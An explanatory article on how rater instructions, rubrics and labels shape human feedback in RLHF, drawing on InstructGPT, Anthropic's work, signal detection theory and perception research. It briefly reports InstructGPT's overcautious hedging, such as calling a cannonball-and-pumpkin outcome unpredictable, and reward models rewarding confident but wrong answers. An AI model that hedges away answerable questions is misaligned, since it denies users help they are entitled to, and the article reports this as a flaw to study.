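# How instructions, rubrics and labels affect human feedback for AI training

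## What does a rater do, and what could an instruction change?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Such a model will reproduce the false and abusive parts of that text as readily as the useful parts. It is hard to write a formula for what makes one answer better than another, but people can often tell which is better when they see the two side by side. So developers hire raters, many of them contractors or crowdworkers, to read a model's answers and choose between them, score them or sort them into categories.

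Raters need some idea of what to look for, so a developer may give them a page of instructions, a list of criteria, a set of named boxes to tick, or a tip from a specialist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the wider field, notes that human judgements vary with instructions, as well as with culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design. It is much less clear what the instructions change. A rater with better guidance might notice more in an answer, care about different things in it, or think exactly what she did before but record something different.

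### From a choice to a reward

The usual reference point is still the pipeline OpenAI built for its InstructGPT models, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It had three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Second, raters ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Third, a learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher numbers, with a penalty for moving far from the version that imitated the contractors. Raters took no part in this third step, because the reward model scored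 the answers instead.

To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are two answers to it. P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater who sees both prefers A. The reward model's score for A as an answer to x is r(x, A), and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A and B score the same, the probability that the rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 higher than B, and about 88% if A scores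 2 higher.

To train the reward model, the developer starts from the raters' choices and uses the formula to find scores that make those choices probable. For a pair in which the rater preferred y_w to y_l, the loss (the quantity training tries to reduce) is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss is large when the reward model scores y_l well above y_w. Ouyang and colleagues average it over all the pairs from a prompt.

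At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone closely predicted the probabilities of their crowdworkers' choices. But if raters overlook something, a reward model that predicts their choices well will reflect that oversight in its predictions.

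Training uses very little of a rater's judgement. OpenAI dropped ties. Anthropic let its crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Neither the formula nor the loss includes the rater's reasons.

### A wrong dose

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Answer A is warm, well organised and covers the next two questions the user is likely to ask, but it gives the limit as 8 grams. Answer B gives the usual limit, 4 grams, in a couple of flat sentences. Seven raters in ten pick A. A reward model that fits those choices has to score A about 0.85 above B, and the language model will drift towards answers like A. These choices don't determine whether it will learn to write friendly prose or to recommend excessive doses.

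With a bare instruction to pick the more helpful answer, each rater decides for herself what to look at and what counts. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with described score levels. It might include "accuracy, 1 to 5, where 1 means that a reader who acted on the answer could come to harm". The rater now has to enter something about accuracy and can't let the pleasant tone stand in for it. She still doesn't know the right dose unless somebody has written it into the rubric. (Developers also turn rubric scores directly into rewards, but the rubric here is an aid to a person.)

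A category label is a name that the rater must apply to an item or sees attached to it. InstructGPT's raters answered yes or no to a series of these for every output, including "Gives harmful advice" and "Hallucination". For answer A, the rater would have to decide whether a doubled dose counts as harmful advice, which she might not otherwise have considered. OpenAI dropped an early category, "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would eventually use the text. A label that names an item's origin, such as "AI-generated" or "written by a doctor", is a source label. It gives the rater information that she could not have got from the answer itself.

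Expert priming means giving a rater a specialist's advice before she judges the answers. A pharmacist might offer a hint ("check the daily total first") or a verdict ("I'd call A unsafe"). A rater given the hint still has to find the error, but one given the verdict could choose B without reading either answer.

Real tasks mix these. In the InstructGPT interface, raters gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and worked through the yes/no categories before ranking the answers against each other. Someone who has just considered whether an answer gives harmful advice still has that question in mind when ranking, so the categories may well have prompted raters to consider harm in their rankings.

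### Noticing, weighting, report

A rater comparing two answers does at least three things. She notices features of the answers, gives some features more weight than others, and reports a choice, score or category. Guidance could affect any of these steps.

A rater might pick A because the 8 grams was in the fourth paragraph and she skimmed it. A hint to check the dose would draw her attention to the number but wouldn't tell her that it is too high, so unless she looks up the limit, she may still pick A. Anthropic's experience suggests that asking raters to check has only a weak effect. The company told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to fact-check specific claims, though the researchers did not expect much checking. Bai and colleagues report that the workers often preferred answers with dead web links, which they could have discovered with one click. One can't tell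 from the recorded choices whether the workers didn't click the links or clicked and didn't mind.

A rater may notice a flaw but think the answer's virtues outweigh it. Instructions can change her choice by changing which qualities take priority, as OpenAI did within one project. Raters labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations OpenAI reversed the order. An answer that was much more helpful than its rival and only slightly less truthful or harmless could still win, except in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice. Under the evaluation rules, a rater who has spotted the overdose in A should therefore put B first. Under the training rules, she could justify choosing A if she thinks the rest of it is far more useful, though one could reply that a wrong dose is no help at all. A rater who has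 missed the overdose will choose A under both sets of rules, because changing the priorities doesn't help her see the flaw.

An instruction can change what a rater reports without changing her judgement. Anthropic collected its harmlessness data by having crowdworkers provoke the model and choose the more *harmful* of two responses. Someone who knows that A is dangerous enters B in the helpfulness task and A in this one. Cases in which the rater is unsure are more troublesome. A rule such as "if in doubt, mark it harmful" will produce more "harmful" entries without making raters any better at telling safe answers from dangerous ones. Psychologists call this a change in criterion without a change in sensitivity. A rater may also enter what she expects her employer to want. OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%, which gave applicants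 some reason to guess the researchers' views.

The steps affect one another. A rater who has learned that doses matter more than tone will probably start to look for doses, so an instruction about how to weigh the two may also change what she notices.

Raters may also not have settled weights before they see the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, that the standard pipeline assumes each rater has a preference about the output and that the task captures it, and that few developers check these assumptions. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever stood out to them. Raters may also read the same word differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a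 third, and a consistency check won't catch the difference if each rater applies her own reading consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues' own analysis covers two existing datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows a large effect of whose ratings a developer keeps, but it doesn't test the effect of instructions. They also accept that raters probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The paracetamol case partly fits that description, because the correct dose is a matter of fact. But a rater might decide on the spot how much warmth should make up for how much error, with the instructions as the most prominent thing in front of her.

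"Perceive" can have two senses here. Psychologists of perception often use it for how a thing looks, such as whether one line seems longer than another. In the other sense, a rater perceives, or notices, the error in answer A when she has read "8 grams" and understood that it is too much for one day. A rubric does not change how the number looks on the screen. The two senses are closer for pictures, since the flaw may be something that looks wrong. For text, an experiment on whether a name changes the apparent shade of a colour can suggest how guidance might work, but a hint could help a rater catch an overdose she would otherwise have missed even if every letter looks the same to her.

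### Two early sets of instructions

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic took nearly opposite views of how much to tell raters. OpenAI trained its contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task, answered questions in a shared chat room and amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, as a result, the models were learning the preferences of the researchers who wrote the instructions as well as those of the raters. They also suspected that one instruction had contributed to InstructGPT's tendency to hedge. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The team had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that raters had therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.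 They called for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the model.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words themselves. They selected workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement on labels, in the hope that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for looser control. They did give workers some guidance, though. In a page of expanded instructions, they warned workers to be very careful not to reward the AI for a falsehood and gave examples, including a confident answer about pets that contained an invented statistic and bad advice. In a later message to selected workers, they suggested treating factual inaccuracy in vital information as harmful, which would cover answer A.

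The published figures aren't comparable enough to show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's approach produced better labels. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The raters and the material were different, and so was the kind of agreement measured. OpenAI's screening doesn't obviously explain its higher figure, since contractors it hired without the screening test agreed with one another slightly more, about 77% of the time.

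Anthropic's reward model failed on a case similar to the paracetamol one. The researchers wrote two replies to a question about US presidential elections. One admitted ignorance and suggested a search, and the other was thorough, well written and subtly wrong. The reward model scored the wrong reply much higher. However, the honest reply, unlike answer B, was useless, and the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so human-written replies were unlike its training data.

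In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) interprets the contrast as a difference in the rater's role. On this reading, OpenAI mostly used raters to extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers had no time for, while Anthropic mostly treated raters' judgements as independent evidence. Coyne adds a third role, in which raters have authority because they represent the public. Small changes of wording can move a rater between these roles. If she is asked "Which best fits company policy?", she applies the guidelines. If she is asked "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?", she relies on what she knows about paracetamol. If she is asked whether the system should be able to give such an answer at all, she is helping to make the rule.

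Coyne thinks OpenAI's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left raters unsure which role they had, and that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement in the field. However, all 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But fewer than half the contractors replied, and two people can both find an instruction clear but interpret it differently.

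Detailed instructions soon returned, but with a language model following them instead of crowdworkers. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained the initial models on human feedback about helpfulness only. For harmlessness, a language model applied written principles that people had chosen. Coyne notes that these principles were more specific than a bare request to avoid harm.

### What developers disclose now

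The developers' instructions that Coyne (2026) examines come from papers published between 2019 and 2022. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey of disclosure, covers later practice. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which is about the instructions the developer provides for each of its five largest sources of new human-generated data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the addition of companies, but Wan and colleagues also found that some firms had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. The average over all 100 indicators is a poor guide to scores on the one about instructions. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model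 developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the index team compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. The reports cover models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.

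## How can a change in perception be told from a change in report?

Suppose a developer gives raters a rubric with a line about accuracy, and they begin to report more errors. They may be catching errors they used to miss, or they may just be quicker to report an error when unsure. The total number of reports would rise either way, but raters who are only quicker to report will also report more errors in sound answers. To tell the difference, the developer has to know in advance which answers are wrong. The simplest way is to insert errors into some answers (seeded flaws), leave the others sound, and check the raters' reports against the known errors.

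### Hits and false alarms

When a rater reports a flaw, the report is a hit if the flaw is there and a false alarm if it isn't. Signal detection theory uses the rates of hits and false alarms to estimate separately how well the rater can tell flawed answers from sound ones and how readily the rater reports a flaw. Psychologists have had the theory since the 1950s, and, as Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, it became their main way of analysing experiments in which people try to detect a dim pattern or a quiet sound.

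In the theory, every answer leaves the rater with some amount of evidence that it contains a flaw. The amount varies, because some sound answers seem fishy and some flawed ones seem fine. In the simplest version, the evidence from sound answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from flawed answers follows a curve of the same width with a mean of d′. The rater reports a flaw whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, k. Her hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are then

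H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. If z is the inverse of Φ, then z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k, which gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = k − d′/2

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the distance from the point halfway between the curves to the rater's threshold. A rater with a positive c needs a lot of evidence before she reports a flaw, and one with a negative c needs little.

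Suppose raters without a rubric catch 60% of the seeded flaws and raise false alarms on 20% of the sound answers. Since z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.2) is −0.842, d′ is about 1.10 and c is about 0.29. The table adds two results a rubric might produce.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Rubric moves only the criterion | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
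| Rubric raises sensitivity | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

If raters catch 80% of flaws with a rubric and 60% without it, the rubric may not have improved their perception. If their false alarms have also doubled, from 20% to 40%, they are no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones and have only become more willing to report flaws. When flaws are rare, most of the added reports can be false. Among 1,000 answers of which 100 are flawed, these raters would make 20 more true reports and 180 more false ones.

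Instructions alone can produce a shift of this kind. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, researchers told people to concentrate on detecting targets in some blocks of trials and on avoiding false alarms in others. The average c was −0.13 under the first instruction and 0.73 under the second, while d′ stayed about the same. Everyone's c shifted in the intended direction, but by between 0.23 and 1.54, so raters who read the same instructions may end up with quite different standards.

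A low criterion can be reasonable. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory*, point out that when people judge a defendant's guilt or decide whether to tell a doctor about a symptom, the evidence is uncertain and mistakes have consequences. A rater who thinks missing an overdose is far worse than falsely reporting one should report a possible overdose even when the evidence is weak.

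### When d′ and c mislead

A change in perception can shift c and leave d′ unchanged, so these measures cannot reliably separate perception from report. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards than if they point inwards. They simulated ten observers who each made 1,000 judgements of whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The simulated tails changed how long the lines looked by about 13%, while the observers' threshold stayed at 6 cm. The simulated effect was therefore perceptual, but it appeared in c and not in d′.

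The arithmetic is simple if the tails add or subtract the same 0.8 cm for both lines. The lines still look 2 cm apart. With the simulation's standard deviation of 1.2 cm, d′ is 2/1.2, or about 1.67, whichever way the tails point. But both curves have slid past a fixed threshold, so c goes from about 0.67 with inward tails to −0.67 with outward ones. When Witt and colleagues simulated observers whose threshold moved and whose perception didn't, they got similar values of d′ and c. (The shift has to be equal for this to work. A strict 13% would move the long line further than the short one and change d′ as well.)

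Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which some trials contain no stimulus. An illusion can't change how an absent stimulus looks, so it moves only one of the curves, and d′ changes. Rating AI outputs rarely fits this exception, because even a sound answer gives raters text to judge. If a rubric makes every answer seem more dubious, raters may produce the 80% and 40% in the table while reporting exactly what they think. Still, the figures suggest that the rubric hasn't helped them tell flawed answers from sound ones.

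Researchers can also go wrong by throwing out any result that the criterion might explain. *Who's afraid of response bias?* notes that observers who say they didn't see a stimulus may mean only that they saw it less well than the other stimuli in the experiment. Likewise, a rater who reports no flaw in a response might mean only that it was less bad than the last one.

A rise in d′ doesn't prove that raters notice more, either. The simple form of the theory assumes that a rater has a fixed threshold, but *Decision noise* (2008) argues that people may not be able to hold one. If the threshold varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of τ, the measured d′ is the true value divided by √(1 + τ²). A rater with a true d′ of 1.68 will therefore have a measured d′ of only about 1.1 if τ is 1.17. A rubric could raise her measured d′ to 1.68 just by steadying her threshold, or by stopping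 her from treating a friendly tone as a sign of accuracy. In either case, she would be making better use of what she had already noticed.

Memory can affect d′ too. In an experiment in *Seeing the unseen?*, people watched clips and said whether they had seen a particular moment of release. Their d′ was 2.75 when the rest of the clip did not imply the missing moment and 1.44 when it did, with no significant difference in c. The researchers took this as evidence of distorted perception, but viewers answered after the clips, so they might instead have filled the gap in their memory.

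The two curves may not be equally wide. Some seeded flaws will be glaring and others subtle, so the evidence from flawed answers probably varies more. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.5, and a rater starts at 60% hits and 20% false alarms. If she lowers her threshold until she reaches 40% false alarms, she will catch 74% of the flaws. The usual formula will then show d′ falling from 1.10 to 0.90, although only her threshold has moved. One remedy is to ask raters how sure they are. Each level of confidence serves as a separate threshold, and researchers can estimate the relative widths of the curves from the hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds.

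### What response times add

Two groups of raters can have the same hits and false alarms and reach them by different routes. The drift-diffusion model uses the time that people take to work out which route they took. It describes a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts somewhere between two bounds and wanders until it hits one of them. If the bounds are 0 for "sound" and a for "flawed", the starting point is x₀, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

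P("flawed") = [1 − exp(−2v·x₀)] / [1 − exp(−2v·a)]

Here v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence pushes the total towards "flawed". It is negative when the evidence favours "sound". A rater who expects flaws starts nearer to the upper bound, and one who wants to be careful sets the bounds further apart.

The table's first two rows show that the model can explain the same hit and false-alarm rates in two ways. Suppose a is 1 and the drift rate is 0.90 for flawed answers and −0.90 for sound ones. If the rubric moves a rater's starting point from 0.39 to 0.61, her hits rise from 60% to 80% and her false alarms from 20% to 40%. The same rates could also arise with her starting point fixed at 0.5, if her drift rates for flawed and sound answers were 0.41 and −1.39 without the rubric, and 1.39 and −0.41 with it. In that case, the rubric would have added 0.98 to the drift for every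 answer.

The two explanations predict different response times. If the starting point has moved, raters report "flawed" faster and "sound" more slowly, even for the same answer. In this example, the average decision time falls by 27% for "flawed" and rises by 38% for "sound". If the drift has changed and the starting point is central, the two reports take the same average time for any given answer. Flawed answers then take 12% less time than before, whichever report the rater makes.

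Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, applied this reasoning to a well-known effect in which a neutral face looks sad to people who have been looking at a happy face for a while. If the change were purely sensory, as psychologists commonly assume, choices and response times should shift together along the scale from happy to sad. The choices did shift, but people also responded faster overall, and faster still when they chose the expression opposite to the one they had been looking at. Witthoft and colleagues inferred that both the sensory evidence and the amount of it people required for each choice had changed.

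For a rater, a changed drift rate would be weaker evidence about perception than it is in an experiment on faces. Drift rate is the speed at which reading leads to a verdict, and it depends on both what she notices and how much weight she gives it. Suppose she has always noticed the 8 grams in the paracetamol answer but thought it unimportant. Once she reads in a rubric that doses matter, the same number will move her towards "flawed" much faster. An equal addition to every drift rate, as in the example, might even mean that she has changed how much suspicion she considers normal, which is closer to a change in standard than a change in perception.

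### The six pitfalls and the El Greco fallacy

Most experiments on whether thought alters perception concern vision. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 160 papers since 1995 that reported such effects. These papers report, for example, that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks and that rooms look darker to people who have been thinking about their misdeeds. Firestone and Scholl argue that none of this work gives compelling evidence that beliefs, desires or language directly change what people see, because every study falls into at least one of six pitfalls.

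One pitfall is to look only for results that would confirm a theory, and not for cases where the theory predicts no effect. Firestone and Scholl's argument against this starts with the El Greco fallacy, an error in art history. El Greco painted strangely elongated figures, and some people once thought he had a severe astigmatism and painted the world as he saw it, stretched. But if his eyes stretched his sitters, they also stretched his canvas. A figure of normal proportions on the canvas would have looked to him just as elongated as the sitter, so he would have had no reason to make it longer. Because the two distortions cancel out, the way things looked to him can't explain why he painted elongated figures.

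Firestone and Scholl turned the fallacy into a test. In the original experiment on misdeeds, people rated the brightness of the room on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl had people choose a matching grey patch instead. If guilt makes everything look darker, it should darken the patches as much as the room, and the effect should vanish. But people who had thought about unethical acts still chose darker patches. Firestone and Scholl also retested a report that a doorway-like gap looks narrower to someone holding a wide rod. People had originally matched the gap with a measuring tape, and in the new version they matched it with a second gap. The rod should have made both gaps look equally narrow, which would have cancelled the effect, but the effect survived again.

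Asking raters to compare two AI answers automatically applies the El Greco test. If a rubric made every answer look less accurate by the same amount, the choice between them wouldn't change. Similarly, a constant added to both scores cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. So if the rubric does change raters' choices, the reason can't be a uniform drop in how accurate the answers look to them. The test doesn't cover a rubric that helps raters see a flaw in only one answer.

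Researchers can also mistake judgement for perception. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. In a follow-up that Firestone and Scholl describe, Woods and colleagues asked some people how far away the target visually appeared and others how far away they felt it was, all things considered. The ball's weight affected only the second group's estimates. The throwers seem to have seen the same distance and drawn a conclusion about it from the effort of throwing.

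People may also guess what the experimenter wants and answer accordingly. In one study, wearing a heavy backpack did not affect participants' estimates of a slope when they were told that the backpack held monitoring equipment. Without that explanation, it affected only the estimates of participants who had worked out the hypothesis. Raters who receive a rubric on safety can similarly guess what the developer wants.

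Differences between the items themselves can also affect raters' judgments. In an influential experiment, a Black face looked darker than a White face although the two photographs had the same average luminance. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until most people thought both faces were of the same race. Those people still judged the blurred Black face to be darker, so shading might explain the original result, though Firestone and Scholl accept that race could still explain some of it. Similarly, if researchers add flaws to some answers and those answers are also longer or clumsier, raters can correctly identify them as flawed without noticing the added flaws.

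Effects on memory can also be mistaken for effects on perception. Firestone's *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* discusses a finding that people recognise moral words such as "illegal" more easily than morally neutral words when each appears for about a twentieth of a second. But the moral words were related to one another, unlike the neutral words, so reading "crime" may have made "guilty" easier to recognise, as reading "nurse" does for "doctor". Firestone and Scholl raise the same worry about experiments in which verbal labels speed up the search for a shape.

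The remaining pitfall, attention, matters most for raters. People can decide where to look, and what they attend to can appear clearer, larger or more detailed. Firestone and Scholl compare this to turning off the lights, which changes what a person sees only by changing what reaches her eyes. The room would be just as dark if she had hit the switch by accident. In their view, a belief that changes perception only by redirecting attention hasn't changed how perception works.

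### What the critics replied

In *Task demand not so damning*, one of the 34 commentaries printed with *Cognition does not affect perception*, Balcetis and Cole (2016) defend their finding that desirable things look closer. They argue that a cover story doesn't remove the pressure to please the experimenter, because participants can guess what is expected under that story too. They prefer measures where a participant who wanted to help wouldn't know how to respond. In one experiment, people had to stand at a set distance from either chocolates or dog faeces. If chocolate looks closer, people have to stand further away from it to make the distance look right, and few would guess that this was the prediction. The experiment deals well with the worry about guessing, but it doesn't show whether people saw a shorter distance or only judged it to be shorter.

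In *Attention and memory-driven effects in action studies*, Tseng, Lane and Bridgeman (2016) agree with Firestone and Scholl about attention and warn that better performance doesn't always mean better perception. Researchers often measure performance to rule out effects of judgement, since participants can't fake a better score. Tseng and a colleague had done this in a study of whether people see things better near their hands. But when they analysed the hits by location, correct responses had shifted towards the right side of the screen. They concluded that the hands had drawn attention to that area, not improved vision. Tests with seeded flaws also measure performance, so a higher d′ could likewise come from a change in where raters look.

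Critics doubt that attention can be dismissed so easily. One of the 34 commentaries argues, according to its title, that attention driven by thought penetrates the later stages of vision but not the early ones. Firestone and Scholl accept that attention can sometimes change the content of perception in richer ways than a shift of focus, and that their evidence on this pitfall is thinner than on the others.

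*Perception, as you make it* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of sine-wave speech, a recording reduced to a few whistling tones. Most people hear squeaks until somebody tells them that it is speech, and sometimes they also need to know the words. Then they hear a voice, and they can't fully go back to hearing squeaks. This change is hard to explain by where listeners direct their attention. One could still call it recognition and treat it as a case of the pitfall about memory, but then it is hard to say what would count as an effect on perception.

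The answer depends on whether perception and judgement are separate at all, which researchers dispute. Firestone and Scholl think visual illusions make the difference plain, because a person can know that two greys are identical and still see them as different. Vinson and colleagues reply that even detecting a simple feature on request requires people to understand the instructions, remember them and direct their attention, all while they perceive. *Perception, cognition, and delusion* (2016), another commentary, cites theorists who hold that perceiving and believing are both inferences from evidence and so do not differ in kind.

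Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled for raters of text. The argument from illusions hardly applies to a written answer, because a reader who knows that it says "8 grams" doesn't still see "4 grams". If a pharmacist's hint directs a rater to the line with the dose, Firestone and Scholl would say that it has only changed the input to her vision, but a developer who wants raters to catch overdoses wants that change. The developer can usefully separate what a rater notices from how much weight she gives it by asking two questions, much as Woods and colleagues did. "What daily limit did the answer give?" tests whether she took in the number, while her response to "How good is the answer?" also depends on the weight she gives it.

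### Tests for people who read long answers

Another test is to vary when raters get a hint. A hint given before an answer can change how a rater reads it, but one given after she has read the answer and can no longer see it can change only what she recalls, how she weighs it and what she reports. Suppose that d′ is 1.10 without a hint and 1.68 with a hint beforehand. If d′ is still 1.10 with a hint afterwards, the early hint probably changed what raters took in. If d′ is also 1.68 with a hint afterwards, raters had already taken in what they needed and the hint helped them use it.

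This works for long text only if the rater can no longer see the answer and the developer allows for forgetting. A rater who can scroll back will read the answer again with the hint in mind. By the end of a long answer, she may also have forgotten a number that she understood when she read it, and a late hint can't bring it back. Memory can create effects as well as hide them. Tseng and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had thrown a marble into a hole judged the hole to be bigger than people who had missed did, but only when the experimenters covered the hole after the throw. Asking both groups about the dose before the late hint arrives would show how much they still remember.

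A developer can also take the rubric away from raters who have worked with it and have them judge new answers with new seeded flaws. If d′ stays high, that suggests the raters have learned something about finding or judging flaws. The rubric may have worked only as a reminder if d′ falls back. A lasting change in c is harder to interpret, because raters may keep applying a standard they think their employer prefers. This test suits long text well, as long as the new flaws aren't copies of the old ones.

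Paying people for accuracy discourages them from saying whatever seems welcome. Balcetis and Cole showed people a letter to one eye and a number to the other, with prize points for one kind of image and penalties for the other. They also rewarded people for reporting everything they saw, but participants still mostly reported only the image that earned points. This makes deliberate misreporting a less likely explanation. However, payment can't correct a sincere mistake, and a rater may honestly believe that an answer is fine because the rubric didn't mention doses.

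Payment can also create a new bias. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) explains that observers can adjust their criterion to suit the rewards for different outcomes. If a share p of the answers is flawed and every correct report earns the same, a rater earns most by setting the criterion c to ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′. With a d′ of 1.10 and flaws in 10% of the answers, c should be about 2.0. She will then catch only 7% of the flaws and be right about 90% of the time, hardly more often than if she never reported a flaw. A developer can avoid this by seeding flaws in half of the answers or by paying more for a hit. Payment may also make raters read long answers more carefully, so the groups with and without guidance should be paid on the same terms.

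Eye tracking works fairly well for long answers. If a rater's eyes never reach the line with the dose, she hasn't read it, and a hint that brings them there has changed what she could take in. If her eyes do reach the line, that is weaker evidence that she took it in, because they can pass over "8 grams" while she is thinking about something else. Similarly, Firestone and Scholl cite experiments in which people watching a basketball pass from player to player fail to see a dancing gorilla.

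Brain recordings are harder to use. Firestone and Scholl note that parts of the visual cortex also take part in imagery, recall and the processing of rewards, so activity there doesn't show that somebody is seeing differently. Researchers have used recordings to support both kinds of conclusion. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination is Related to Asymmetric Interhemispheric Alpha Traveling Waves* (2025) interpreted a shift in c as perceptual because it came with an asymmetry in brain waves towards the back of the head. *Boosts in brain signal variability* found that a change in brain activity accompanied a shift in decision bias produced by the instructions. When somebody reads a long answer, it is also hard to know which moment of reading the signal belongs to.

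The drift-diffusion model is the least suitable because fitting it requires a great many quick decisions. Witthoft and colleagues discarded any response that took more than five seconds, and each of their six volunteers made roughly 6,000 judgements or more over about 13 hours. They still had too few trials to model each person reliably, so they pooled the volunteers' data for the main analysis. A rater, by contrast, may spend several minutes on one answer, mostly reading, rereading and perhaps looking something up.

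Seeded flaws and signal detection theory remain practical, but they take more answers than one might expect. With 50 flawed and 50 sound answers in each condition, and independent judgements, the difference between a d′ of 1.10 and one of 1.68 has a standard error of about 0.39, so a difference that size could easily be chance. About 175 answers of each kind per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller problem is that a rater who catches every flaw has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual solution, which *Seeing the unseen?* used, is to count half a trial as wrong, so that 20 flaws caught out of 20 become 19.5.

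## How much does the wording of the task change the labels?

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can change the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television rather than whether it should "allow" them. They add that opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones. Whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or offensive is at least partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether it gives the right dose of paracetamol.

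Researchers have tested whether the same thing happens to the labels that train AI systems. Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2023, and most concern content moderation, where raters sort posts or pictures, rather than the ranking of chatbot answers. They provide strong evidence that wording and layout change what raters enter. It is much harder to tell whether raters noticed different things, weighed them differently or only reported them differently, because almost none of the items had a known right answer.

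### Is the dog large, or does it break the rule?

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that asking raters whether something breaks a rule gives different results from asking them only about the facts that decide it, though the two should logically agree. For example, a developer who wants a model to enforce an apartment building's rule against large dogs could ask raters whether each dog breaks the rule, or ask only whether each dog is large and work out the verdict from the answers.

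The team wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 crowdworkers judged every item under each form of the question. One group, which never saw the rule, said whether each of the three features was present. If a worker said yes to at least one, the researchers counted that worker's response as a violation label. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their verdict.

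Raters who saw the rule found fewer violations. The average violation rate was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and pets, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, they also reported the feature itself less often. For example, fewer of them said that a given dog was large.

The labels differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Chance alone could explain the figure for comments, because a test at the 5% level gives false positives on up to 5% of unchanged items, but the average shift across all the comments was still significant. Items that divided the raters were usually more affected. Among meals on which at least 20% of the raters without the rule had disagreed, the labels differed significantly on 63%.

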